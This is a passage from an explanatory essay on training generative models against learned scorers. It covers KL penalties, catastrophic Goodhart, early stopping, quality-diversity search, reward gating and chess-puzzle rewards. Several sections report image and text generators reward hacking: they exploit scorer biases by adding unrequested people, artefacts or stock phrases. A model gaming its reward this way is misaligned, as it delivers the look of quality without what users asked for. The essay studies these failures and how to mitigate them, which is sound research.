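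The next table shows the effect on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some general knowledge. For example, "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce an image of mooncakes. GPT-4o scored the images.

| Version of Janus-Pro | Training reward | Match with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| | HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
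| | HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| | HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| | HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| | HPS + GDino | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| | HPS + GDino + ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

HPS training raised the small model's scores for realism, prompt match and aesthetic quality, so the result was better than the starting point despite the artefacts. For the large model, it raised aesthetic quality but lowered realism and prompt match. If the user wants realism, this meets even the stricter definition of reward hacking. With GDino added, all three scores ended above the untrained model's.

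ArtifactReward brought large gains in realism in all of these comparisons, with some loss in aesthetic score. Hong and colleagues plausibly attribute the loss to less exaggerated colour. But GPT-4o is an AI judge with blind spots of its own, and ArtifactReward still ranked the flawed image higher in 39 pairs, so longer training could exploit such errors. The optimised question also includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic style and surreal elements, but a test that rewards realism can't show whether the model avoids penalising a cubist portrait, for example.

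Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, saw different artefacts when they trained another generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with their own reward model. PickScore, a scorer not used in the training, rose with the reward at first, then stalled or fell. By step 780 the generator was adding people to scenes whose prompts hadn't mentioned any, and prompts that didn't ask for a photograph increasingly produced animation-style pictures. Liu and colleagues had noticed that their reward model gave higher scores to images with people in them.

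The fault becomes obvious only across many prompts, as the same additions (a person or an animated style) keep turning up. Neither is wrong in itself, and a user shown one such image might not object.

### Fiction full of striking phrases

Written fiction may have a similar problem. The blog Astral Codex Ten discusses an essay by the writer Nostalgebraist on stories by R1, a language model from early 2025, and by an experimental OpenAI fiction model. The stories rely on what Nostalgebraist calls the "eyeball kick", a flashy phrase that impresses at once. In one, a woman's shadow comes loose and she finds it "coiled beneath the kitchen table like a serpent made of smoke". Another writer, Coagulopath, lists recurring habits: a small stock of images, such as echoes, whispers and heartbeats; abstract things joined to concrete ones; and many sentences that reject one description in favour of another.

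Some of these phrases make sense, and any of them might work once. They become grating when one arrives every three sentences.

Astral Codex Ten supposes that the models picked up these habits because people with little training rated samples of their writing, and the models learned superficial tricks that work on such readers. This fits the facts, since a rater who reads one story quickly will notice a striking phrase but can't notice that the next ten stories share it. But the explanation rests on a guess about how the models were trained, and no experiment supports it. The habits could also have come from the text that the models first learned from. To test the explanation fairly, researchers could train two copies of one model, one on quick ratings of single stories and the other on slow ratings by readers who had seen many, and compare the results.

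Astral Codex Ten has a parallel from before language models. A Kenyan writer recalls preparing for a school exam that gave pupils 40 minutes to write a composition marked out of 40. They memorised lists of "wow words", opened with a proverb, and had characters stride purposefully instead of walking. The writer says people now mistake this style for a machine's.

### The KL penalty

The usual safeguard in training is the KL penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$. If the penalty has weight $\beta$, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty has an exact formula:

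$$\pi^*(x\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,\pi_0(x\mid c)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta}.$$

$Z(c)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt $c$ add up to 1. Each extra point of reward multiplies an image's relative probability by $e^{1/\beta}$. If one image scores three points more than another, optimisation multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 20 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 400 when $\beta = 0.5$.

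Suppose one image in 10,000 has a flaw that earns it ten extra points, and all the others score the same. With the penalty set at $\beta = 2$, the flawed images would make up about 1.5 percent of the output under this formula, compared with 69 percent at $\beta = 1$. The right value of $\beta$ depends on the size of the largest errors, which developers seldom know.

If the errors are heavy-tailed, no value of $\beta$ works. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that some policies then achieve arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model. The formula also breaks down, because $Z$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's output, is infinite for every $\beta$ when the reward is heavy-tailed.

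A policy can raise its average reward while staying close to the original policy if it very rarely produces an extremely overrated output. Suppose the original policy scores above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. A new policy that produces such outputs with probability $10/t$, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 10 points of average reward. For $t = 1{,}000$, it does so 1 percent of the time, and its KL divergence from the original is about 0.16. For $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, it does so once in 100,000 outputs, and the divergence is about 0.0003. The average reward rises, but almost all of the output is exactly as good as it was before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

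They also prove that loosening the penalty raises true value without limit if value has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of value.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for language. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normally distributed. A search for overrated texts turned up little. A policy that used the best text they found 1 percent of the time would gain about 0.02 points at a KL divergence of 13.35. So catastrophic Goodhart doesn't seem to be a danger for these models. But sampling reveals little about the far end of a tail, the errors are probably not independent of value, and nobody has shown that image scorers behave the same way.

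The penalty also limits discovery. The formula multiplies the starting model's probability, so an image the starting model would never produce keeps a probability of zero, however good it is.

### Stopping early

If value rises before it falls, a developer can try to stop near the peak. Karwowski and colleagues give a rule that provably avoids a Goodhart drop. It needs an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, like the angle between north-east and north in the room. Training stops at the first step for which

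$$\frac{\hat J(\pi_{i+1}) - \hat J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert \hat R \rVert.$$

The numerator is the gain in proxy reward. The denominator is how much behaviour changed, where $\eta_i$ is how often the policy takes each action in each situation. On the right, $\lVert\hat R\rVert$ is the largest possible gain per unit of change. For an angle of 30 degrees the sine is 0.5, so training stops when the gain per unit of change falls below half the maximum. Beyond that point, at least one reward within the permitted angle would go down.

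The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it is pessimistic because it stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward might fall. On average, this lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee also no longer holds if the true angle is larger than the developer's limit. For taste, developers would have to estimate that angle from expert judgements of the generator's output.

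Developers of image models more often track the scores from a second scorer, as Liu and colleagues did with PickScore. This fails if both scorers share the same fault. If both overrated pictures of people, for example, both scores would keep rising while the model added more people that the prompts didn't ask for. Liu and colleagues also found that a KL penalty and similar restraints delayed reward hacking, which gives developers more time to notice it.

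### Open-ended search and the retrained scorer

All these safeguards keep the generator near the scorer's training data, which comes from things that people have already made and compared. Wang and colleagues point out that strong optimisation pushes any generator towards outputs that were scarce in that data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. Open-ended search has to seek such outputs, because a find counts as new when it is unlike what people have already made.

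An archive is safer in one respect than a search for a single winner, because the share of errors in it doesn't grow with the number of candidates examined. If a program keeps the top 1 percent of its candidates, and one in 10,000 is wildly overrated, only about 1 percent of those it keeps are errors. But the program then generates new candidates from the ones it kept. If the new candidates inherit the flaw, a second round of equally strict selection will keep almost nothing but errors.

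Some new things are also easier to judge than others. A picture of a fox made of glass combines two familiar ideas, and a scorer trained on both may judge it accurately. The first cubist painting would have been much harder to judge. Open-ended search is meant to find work as new as that, not only new combinations of familiar ideas.

People can judge the newest finds during a search, and developers can retrain the scorer on those judgements to correct its errors before the search continues. Zhang and colleagues proposed this for OMNI, and there is some evidence that it helps. ArtifactReward, built with 200 labelled images, removed many faults that far larger datasets had missed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves for its own repair method that the best policy under the repaired reward does no worse than the reference policy, but doesn't prove that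 it does better.

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) trains an adversarial reward alongside the image generator to distinguish the generator's pictures from a set of reference pictures. In the printed examples, the resulting images are better than those from ordinary training with PickScore, and a reference set of anime pictures was enough to teach the generator that style. But a reward that favours resemblance to reference pictures is a poor guide to anything new.

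Retraining can also lead to what Wang and colleagues call co-adaptation, where a scorer and a generator that learn from each other end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. This is most likely when an AI judge supplies the new labels, because the judge may have the same weakness that the search has just found.

Retraining the scorer on labels from people can work as long as the search moves in small steps. The scorer then needs to be accurate only slightly beyond the region people have already judged, and they can check the newest candidates it scores highly before the search builds on them. The process can then go only as fast as people can judge. They can judge a warped tennis racket in a second, but their first judgements of a new style of painting, or an idea like Aristarchus's, may be wrong, and retraining on those judgements would make the scorer reject the discovery.

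## Diversity as a value of the whole collection

A search that maximised a scorer's scores could return the same excellent picture a thousand times, even if retraining had removed every error from the scorer. Each copy would deserve its high score, but someone who had asked for a thousand pictures would feel cheated. The collection would lack diversity, which is how different its members are from one another.

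Diversity is a property of a whole collection, whereas quality belongs to a single item and novelty depends on how an item compares with earlier finds. A hundred nearly identical paintings in a style nobody has used before are all novel, but they make a monotonous exhibition. An exhibition with one good painting in each of a hundred familiar styles is diverse, even though nothing in it is new.

### Why a score for each item is not enough

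Training usually maximises the average reward of a generator's output. If the generator produces item $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$, that average is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) \le \max_x r(x).$$

A generator that always produces the top-scoring item earns the maximum reward. If several items tie for the top score, alternating between them earns the same amount, so the reward gives no reason to prefer variety.

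A more accurate score for each item can't fix this. Take someone who wants two pictures, and would rather have a landscape $a$ and a portrait $b$ than two copies of either. If the value $V$ of a pair is the sum of its separate rewards, then

$$V(a,b) = r(a) + r(b) = \frac{V(a,a) + V(b,b)}{2}.$$

The mixed pair's reward is the average of the two repeated pairs' rewards, so it can't be higher than both, whatever reward each item gets. To express a preference for the mixed pair, an item's reward has to depend on what else is in the collection, as it does in novelty search.

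In practice, training can settle on one item even when others are equally good. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the maximising of average reward itself, because a result that the generator already produces often gets larger updates. For example, let a generator produce picture A 60 percent of the time, an equally good picture B 10 percent of the time, and a worthless picture C 30 percent of the time. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the average reward is 0.7. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, the update for each picture is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average:

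$$A:\ 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18, \qquad B:\ 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03, \qquad C:\ 0.3 \times (-0.7) = -0.21.$$

Training therefore strengthens A six times as much as B. Sinha and colleagues argue that perfect exploration would not prevent this collapse, and that the KL penalty and bonuses for randomness only reduce it.

### A world without boredom

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom. It replays a single highly optimised experience forever. Each replay is as good as the one before, yet most people would consider the result a terrible waste.

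The thought experiment is good support for the premise that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of its parts' separate values. Every moment is as good as it can be, so only the repetition can explain the loss. Yudkowsky uses it to support a much larger claim, that leaving out a single human value could make the entire future worthless. One example about boredom can't establish that, and it doesn't show how much or what kind of variety people want.

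Yudkowsky argues in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), against a common view, that intelligence alone does not make a searcher avoid repetition. A searcher that tries new things only to find better ones will explore less as further improvements become unlikely, and then use the best method it has found over and over. In AI-driven discovery, people want diversity both as a means and for its own sake. In Lehman and Stanley's maze, variety was a way to reach the goal and had no further use once a robot got there. Someone choosing among illustrations for a book wants the variety itself.

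How much diversity people want is a separate question. One reader objected in the comments that some people play the racing game *Mario Kart* thousands of times and have a lot of fun.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of good items that differ from one another. A widely used version is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe as follows:

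1. The user chooses a measure of quality and a few features, and divides the range of each feature into intervals. The result is a grid of cells.
2. The program makes some random candidates and puts each one in the cell that matches its features. If several match the same cell, the best one stays.
3. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes an altered copy of the candidate there.
4. It measures the copy's features and quality. If the matching cell is empty or holds something worse, the copy moves in. Otherwise the program discards it.
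5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until time runs out.

Applied to robots, this finds the fastest robot for each combination of height and weight instead of the single fastest robot.

The table shows a short run with pictures, using two features with two intervals each. The quality scores are invented.

| Picture | Altered from | Cell | Quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Random start | Dark, simple | 6 | Fills an empty cell |
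| B | A | Dark, detailed | 4 | Fills an empty cell |
| C | B | Dark, detailed | 7 | Replaces B |
| D | A | Dark, simple | 5 | Discarded, since A is better |
| E | C | Bright, detailed | 3 | Fills an empty cell |
| F | E | Bright, simple | 8 | Fills an empty cell |

The search as a whole tries to raise the QD score, which adds up the quality $f$ of the best item in each cell $C_i$:

$$\sum_i \max_{x \in C_i} f(x).$$

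Here the QD score is $6 + 7 + 3 + 8 = 24$. A second copy of F would add nothing, because F already occupies the only cell where the copy could go. The QD score can therefore express a preference for a landscape and a portrait over two copies of either, provided that the landscape and the portrait belong in different cells.

F is the best picture, but it descends from E, the worst. A search that kept only the two highest scorers would have discarded E and missed this route to F. Mouret and Clune found in preliminary experiments that MAP-Elites often beats conventional methods even at finding a single best solution, because it explores more widely.

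The grid has to stay small, which limits the number of features. With ten intervals per feature, two features make 100 cells and six make a million. The method guarantees diversity only in the chosen features, so the four cells above could all hold portraits of the same woman, as long as the portraits differ in brightness and detail.

### Who chooses the features

In the original method, the user chooses the features. A bad choice can produce a collection like one of Yudkowsky's examples of boredom, playing the same video-game level forever with slightly different pixel colours each time. Yudkowsky thinks people want novelty at a middle level, between tiny details like these and very general activities like thinking, which don't get dull with repetition. This is plausible, but it doesn't identify which features matter in a drawing.

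One alternative is to let a program find the features that distinguish the works. In *Creative Discovery using QD Search*, McCormack, Cruz Gambardella and Krol (2023) trained a neural network to compress 40,000 abstract drawings, reduced the result to two numbers per drawing, and grouped similar drawings into 25 clusters that served as cells. They measured quality by a complexity score that correlated at 0.72 with one designer's ranking of 255 drawings. When they selected for quality alone, the best drawings from 20 runs looked much alike, with large circles, dense ink and similar textures. The search with clusters gave more varied drawings, but some drawings in different clusters still looked similar, which McCormack and colleagues attribute to detail lost in compression. Training a network to compress drawings also does not specifically reward keeping the differences that people notice.

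Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, use judgements of similarity instead. A person sees three items and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. A small model turns each item into a point $z$, and training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

$$\max\left(0,\; m + D(z_1,z_2) - D(z_1,z_3)\right),$$

where $D$ is distance and $z_2$ is the item judged more similar. The loss reaches zero once the less similar item is further away by at least the margin $m$. The coordinates of the points then become the features of a MAP-Elites grid. As the search finds new kinds of items, the program collects more judgements and adjusts the features.

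Two tests had known right answers. In one, the program had to find ways for a robot arm to reach as many positions as possible. In the other, it had to find ways for a robot to get to every part of a maze. Ding and colleagues simulated the human judgements by treating nearby positions as similar. The table gives QD scores, calculated from the true positions, for everything a search found and for what remained in its archive at the end.

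| Source of the features | Arm, all finds | Arm, final archive | Maze, all finds | Maze, final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic compression (best of four versions) | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |
| Judgements collected before the search | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| Judgements collected throughout | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| True positions | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Collecting judgements throughout the search produced nearly as many good finds as using the true positions. The final archives were weaker, particularly in the maze, where they scored about half as much as with the true positions and no better than with the other methods. The learned features led the search to varied places, but the archives didn't keep all of that variety.

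The third task used the image generator Stable Diffusion. A model trained on human judgements of image similarity answered the questions, and CLIP measured quality as the match between image and prompt. The baseline generated the same number of images and kept those with the highest CLIP scores. In a blind comparison on Amazon Mechanical Turk ($n = 50$), 66.7 percent of answers named the quality-diversity images as more diverse and 24.8 percent named the baseline's. Overall, 58.4 percent preferred the quality-diversity images and 31.9 percent preferred the baseline's. For prompts that combine two objects, such as a brown car and a red clock, 52.8 percent chose the quality-diversity images as more accurate and 40.6 percent chose the baseline's. Variety can help with accuracy because the baseline tended to repeat the same mistake, such as colouring the car red as well.

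### Asking a language model

In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write new texts, judge their quality and place them in the grid. To judge quality, the system asks the model whether a text is good and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". It places texts in a similar way, for example by asking whether an opinion is positive or negative, though a person still chooses the questions for both steps.

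The tasks were to write opinions about eating plant-based food and short stories about a spy and a politician. The stories ranged from romance to horror and from happy to tragic endings. According to the AI judge, the method had significantly higher QD scores than all four baselines. Co-authors and colleagues then rated selected texts without knowing which method had produced them, and sorted them into categories. The human QD score in the table combines their quality ratings across these categories.

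| Method | Human QD score | Average quality rating | Agreement between people and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt with examples | 0.767 | 4.13 | 80% |
| The same examples in shuffled order | 0.696 | 3.50 | 70% |
| Examples drawn from all texts so far | 0.606 | 3.30 | 73% |
| Examples drawn from the highest-rated texts | 0.650 | 3.53 | 63% |
| Quality-diversity search | 0.772 | 3.90 | 83% |

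The search therefore did about as well, by human judgement, as repeatedly using a fixed prompt without any search. Selecting only for quality did worse than both, even on quality.

For poetry, GPT-4 filled a grid of five genres and five tones and rated the poems from 1 to 10. The search reached a QD score of 130, compared with 76 for 200 poems written without guidance and 99 for rewriting the same first poem each time. A version that told GPT-4 which genre and tone to aim for filled the grid even better, but so did asking for new poems in randomly chosen genres and tones. Mouret and Clune had already noted that a program able to move directly to any cell doesn't need MAP-Elites. If a generator follows instructions well, the main difficulty is deciding which differences to ask for.

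Those decisions can have side effects. When Bradley and colleagues varied whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected the interaction between the two characters. The researchers suggest having a language model propose features that people would care about, which would also leave more of the judgement of taste to the model.

### Playful goals written as programs

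*Goals as reward-producing programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) applies the same kind of search to games that people might invent. Online participants explored a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys, and each made up a game with a scoring system. The researchers translated 98 of these games by hand into small programs that calculate a score from what a player does. Five common structures, such as throwing an object, accounted for almost half of the material in the programs, but half of the 126 structures occurred only once.

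To learn what makes a game seem human, Davidson and colleagues damaged each real game in 1,024 random ways, which gave 100,352 bad examples. They described every game $g$ by 89 features $\phi(g)$, such as its length and whether its parts refer to one another, and fitted the weights $\theta$ of a score $f(g) = \theta \cdot \phi(g)$. The loss for a real game $g^+$ and a set of damaged games $g_k^-$ was

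$$-\log \frac{e^{f(g^+)}}{e^{f(g^+)} + \sum_k e^{f(g_k^-)}}.$$

This extends the Bradley–Terry loss from one rejected item to many.

MAP-Elites then started from random programs and filled a grid of 2,000 cells. The researchers chose the grid's features, which recorded, for example, how many parts of a game involved throwing balls or stacking blocks. Exactly half of the resulting games scored higher than the median human game. The 98 human games occupied only 47 cells, so almost all of the grid lay outside the range of the examples.

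In 892 evaluations, a hundred people rated human games, generated games from the same cells, and generated games from cells without a human example. Their ratings of the human games and the generated games from the same cells did not differ significantly on any of seven questions. They found the games from the other cells harder to understand, less fun and less like something a person would invent, even though Davidson and colleagues had excluded the ten lowest-scoring games in this group from the analysis. In one game from these cells, the player has to throw golf balls into a bin and stack blocks, but loses four points for each ball that lands in the bin.

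The grid forced the search to include kinds of games for which the learned score was unreliable. Where the score was more reliable, it favoured typical games. People found higher-scoring games more fun and more human, but less creative. Without the grid, a search for the highest score would probably have returned many versions of the most typical game.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generator can also produce varied results without a grid if training gives it a different target. Instead of maximising the reward, it can produce each item with a probability proportional to its reward:

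$$p^*(x) = \frac{r(x)}{\sum_y r(y)}.$$

Equally good items then appear equally often. In the example with pictures A, B and C, the target is 50 percent A, 50 percent B and no C.

Sinha and colleagues aim for this by dividing each reward by the current probability of the item. B is rare, so it earns a large reward whenever it appears, and the size of the reward makes up for its rarity. If $R$ is the sum of all the rewards, which is 2 here, the update for each item becomes $r(x) - R\,\pi(x)$:

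$$A:\ 1 - 2 \times 0.6 = -0.2, \qquad B:\ 1 - 2 \times 0.1 = 0.8, \qquad C:\ 0 - 2 \times 0.3 = -0.6.$$

Training now weakens A and strengthens B until they are equally common.

This doesn't work directly for images, because a generator almost never produces exactly the same one twice. Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, therefore measure how crowded an image's surroundings are. A vision model turns each image in a group into a point $y_i$, and the method divides the image's reward $R_i$ by its density $\rho_i$:

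$$\rho_i = \sum_j \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right), \qquad \tilde R_i = \frac{R_i}{\rho_i}.$$

The width $h$ determines how close two images must be to count as similar. In a group of five images with a reward of 1 each, four nearly identical ones each have a density of about 4, so their rewards fall to about 0.25 each. The fifth image is very different from the others and keeps its full reward.

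Shekhawat and colleagues added this step to GRPO, a common training method that compares each result with the average of its group. They first tested it on a square with four equally rewarding regions. Ordinary GRPO ended up in one region every time. With density scaling, the results were split 25, 25, 26 and 24 percent across the four regions. The average reward fell from 6.96 to 4.59 because the results spread out around all four peaks instead of staying close to one.

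They then trained a language model to rewrite prompts for Stable Diffusion. The table gives results for Qwen3-0.6B on ordinary image captions. The diversity columns use the Vendi score, which can be read as the number of completely different items in a set.

| What the reward measured | Training | Image diversity | Prompt diversity | Match with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Original prompts | 8.60 | – | 0.27 |
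| Match and beauty | GRPO | 8.76 | 1.01 | 0.24 |
| Match and beauty | GRPO with density scaling | 13.04 | 1.43 | 0.24 |
| Match only | GRPO | 9.47 | 1.59 | 0.26 |
| Match only | GRPO with density scaling | 20.13 | 2.43 | 0.22 |

With the combined reward, diversity rose by about half without reducing prompt match. With the match-only reward, diversity more than doubled, but the images fitted the prompts less well. The match-only reward was 1 for any image whose match exceeded 0.2 and 0 for the rest, so a barely acceptable image received the same reward as a perfect one. This encouraged spreading out over the full range of acceptable images.

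Sampling in proportion to reward therefore depends on the sizes of the rewards, while maximising depends only on their order. If one masterpiece has a reward of 10 and a thousand passable pictures have a reward of 1 each, the masterpiece makes up about 1 percent of the output. Adding a constant to every score also changes how often each picture appears. Two pictures with rewards of 1 and 3 appear 25 and 75 percent of the time, but adding 10 to both rewards changes the shares to 46 and 54 percent. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so a developer who sampled this way would have to choose a zero point, and the choice would affect how often the weaker pictures appear.

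### Noise that counts as diversity

A measure of diversity is a proxy too, and random noise can raise it. The Vendi score of $n$ items starts from a table of their similarities, with 1 for identical items and 0 for completely different ones. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of that table divided by $n$, the score is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right).$$

Ten copies of one picture score 1. Ten portraits of different people, with a similarity of 0.5 between any two, score about 5.3. Ten screens of black-and-white static score almost 10 if the similarity measure compares pixels.

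In the experiment with rewritten prompts, ordinary GRPO with the combined reward produced almost the same rewrite every time, with a prompt diversity of 1.01. Its image diversity was still 8.76, and almost all of that must have come from Stable Diffusion's random starting noise. Those pictures may well differ in ways that people care about, but the trained model did not cause the differences. Shekhawat and colleagues acknowledge that this noise affects their image measure. They attribute the gains from density scaling to more varied rewrites. The rewrites did become more varied, but vaguer rewrites could also have contributed, since they leave more of the picture to chance.

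Comparing images with a vision model should filter out static, but the unreadable patterns in the AI-run Picbreeder archives suggest that other kinds of noise can still get through.

Quality-diversity search adds a test of quality, which keeps noise out only if the scorer rates it low. Bradley and colleagues found that their AI judge agreed less well with people about texts that it scored between 0.995 and 1, and they suspect reward hacking. A grid makes such errors more damaging because each cell keeps only its highest-scoring candidate. If a search spreads a million candidates evenly over 100 cells, each cell receives 10,000. If one candidate in every 10,000 is wildly overrated, about 63 of the cells will end up holding one, and a better picture with an accurate score can't displace it. Such errors would stay rare in an archive that kept the top 1 percent of all candidates. An advantage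 of the grid is that a person can look through 100 pictures in a few minutes and empty the bad cells, but the same kind of picture will fill them again unless someone also corrects the scorer.

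## Combining taste with other requirements in one reward

People have requirements besides appeal. A picture can be beautiful, new and unlike everything else in a collection, but still be useless to someone who asked for a bicycle if it doesn't show one. People also want results to be realistic where realism matters and to do no harm, and they want to keep certain decisions for themselves. We can call these requirements, including following the request, alignment preferences.

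Extra appeal can't make up for failing these requirements the way one kind of appeal can make up for another. Someone may happily accept a slightly duller picture if it is more original, but extra beauty doesn't make up for the missing bicycle. A reward function still has to combine appeal and the requirements into one number, or at least one ranking, and how it combines them determines which qualities a search can trade for others.

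### Four ways to combine two scores

In an invented example, a user asks for a red bicycle leaning against a blue door. One scorer rates how well the result matches the request from 0 to 10, and another rates its beauty with no upper limit.

| Picture | Match | Beauty score | Actual beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the bicycle and the door, nicely lit | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| B: a glowing blue door, no bicycle | 2 | 14 | 5 |
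| C: the bicycle and the door, drab | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| D: a brown bicycle and the door, beautifully lit | 6 | 8 | 8 |

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With equal weights, B wins with 16 points to A's 15, because its inflated beauty score outweighs the failed request. With B's actual beauty, its total would be 7, the lowest of the four. Doubling the weight on the match puts A first with 24 points, but only until the search finds a picture that matches the request as poorly as B and has a beauty score above 20. HPSv3 has an error of this kind, a bias towards clean images. A bonus for following a request for blur or grain would have to exceed 5.9 points on average to offset it.

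A threshold stops a high beauty score from making up for a poor match. Suppose a picture receives its beauty score only if its match is at least 8, and gets 0 otherwise. A then wins with 6 points, and B gets 0 however high its beauty score. But the threshold doesn't fix the beauty score itself, so a picture with the right bicycle and the same flaw as B would score 14 and beat A. The threshold also gives D, the most beautiful picture, the same 0 as B.

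Strict priority ranks pictures by match and uses beauty only to break ties. C then beats A by 10 to 9, even though A is much more attractive. When the match score is finely graded, ties almost never happen and beauty almost never counts, so strict priority works better with coarse tests. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) uses a threshold version, in which the lower-priority rewards count only if the higher-priority one isn't negative.

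Pareto methods don't use weights. One picture dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one, and the Pareto front is the set of pictures that no other picture dominates. Here all four pictures are on the front, though B is there only because of the inflated score. The front is useful when a person will choose among the pictures on it and the scores measure different kinds of appeal. It works poorly for enforcing a requirement, because a picture can fail the requirement completely and stay on the front by excelling on another score.

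### Gates in training

Weights have a further weakness when the scores train a generator. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found that if one objective is much easier than the others, a model often concentrates on it whatever the weights. Making every picture glossier, for instance, may be easier than getting the bicycle right. Their remedy is to put the easier reward behind a gate that the harder one has to open:

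$$r_{\text{paid}} = g \cdot r_{\text{easy}},$$

where the gate $g$ is 1 once $r_{\text{hard}}$ reaches a chosen threshold and 0 until then.

In tests on mathematics problems with a limit on answer length, the gate improved the prioritised objective more than a larger weight did. Changing the weights also had more of the intended effect once the gate was in place.

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues found a flaw in how GRPO, the training method described earlier, handles summed rewards. Suppose two pictures are each given two pass-or-fail tests, and the first picture fails both. If the second passes one test, GRPO gives the pair training signals of −0.71 and 0.71. If it passes both, the signals are the same, because GRPO divides by the spread of the totals. Liu and colleagues scale each reward separately before adding them, so the signals become −1.41 and 1.41 when the second picture passes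 both.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, describes a model that learned to raise its reward by getting worse at its task. This stopped once the model could earn rewards for good behaviour only when its answer was correct. The guide recommends adding such a gate instead of adjusting the reward weights. But attempts must pass the gate reasonably often. If only one in 10,000 does, nearly every attempt earns zero and the model has nothing to learn from. To avoid this, the guide suggests training on examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks.

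Multiplying the scores gives a softer gate. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that multiplication and gating are equivalent when the requirement is either met or not met. With graded scores, hard gates made training unstable in its experiments, and multiplication worked better. *CONCUR* (2026) applies gating to writing tasks, which are closer to questions of taste. The share of a task's criteria that a text meets gates the score from a reward model.

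If the match is a fraction multiplied by the beauty score, A scores $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$ and B scores $0.2 \times 14 = 2.8$, so A wins. But beauty can still make up for a poor match, since B would win with a beauty score above 27. Only a match of exactly zero rules a picture out regardless of its beauty score.

### A reward made of tests

Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, mainly at Google DeepMind, built a reward almost entirely out of thresholds in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025). They wanted chess positions with a single solution that a player would find surprising. They first trained a 200-million-parameter network on about 4.4 million puzzles from the chess website Lichess, then used reinforcement learning to improve its output.

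The uniqueness test relies on Stockfish, a strong chess program. Let $w(a \mid s)$ be the program's estimate of the winning chances after move $a$ in position $s$, and let $a^*$ be the best move. The position passes if

$$w(a^* \mid s) - \max_{a \neq a^*} w(a \mid s) \ge 0.5.$$

The estimate runs from −1 to 1. On Lichess's scale, a three-pawn advantage is about 0.50 and a level game is 0. A position therefore barely passes if the best move leads to a three-pawn advantage and the next best leads to a level game. When the solution leads to checkmate, the test instead requires that no other line does.

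To measure surprise, Feng and colleagues compared shallow and deep searches by a chess program. A shallow search stands in for a player's first impression and a deep one for the truth. The main ingredient is the critical depth $d$, the search depth at which Stockfish first finds the move that it will eventually settle on. If $v$ is the value of any piece the move captures, from 1 for a pawn to 9 for a queen, the counter-intuitiveness score is

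$$r_{\text{cnt}} = 0.8 \cdot \frac{d}{50} - 0.1 \cdot \frac{v}{9},$$

and a position needs at least 0.1 to pass. A quiet move found at depth 7 scores 0.112 and passes, while one found at depth 6 scores 0.096 and fails. A move that captures a queen has to stay hidden until depth 13, presumably because players look at captures first.

The weights came from 84 positions that the researchers labelled by hand, 39 as counter-intuitive and 45 as not. They tried many search statistics, including some from the program AlphaZero, and looked for the weights that best ranked the 39 above the 45, as measured by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. The chosen formula scored 0.73 on these positions and 0.74 on another 41, compared with 0.48 and 0.38 for uniqueness alone. The 0.74 may be slightly too high, because the researchers used those 41 positions to choose between versions of the formula.

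Only two of the weights ended up above zero, which helps with so few examples. The score still seems to measure difficulty better than enjoyment. On about 36,000 Lichess puzzles, it had a correlation of 0.34 with difficulty rating but only 0.02 with popularity.

The basic reward combines the tests as follows:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the position is legal and passes both tests,}\\ 0 & \text{if it is legal but fails either test,}\\ -2 & \text{if it is illegal.}\end{cases}$$

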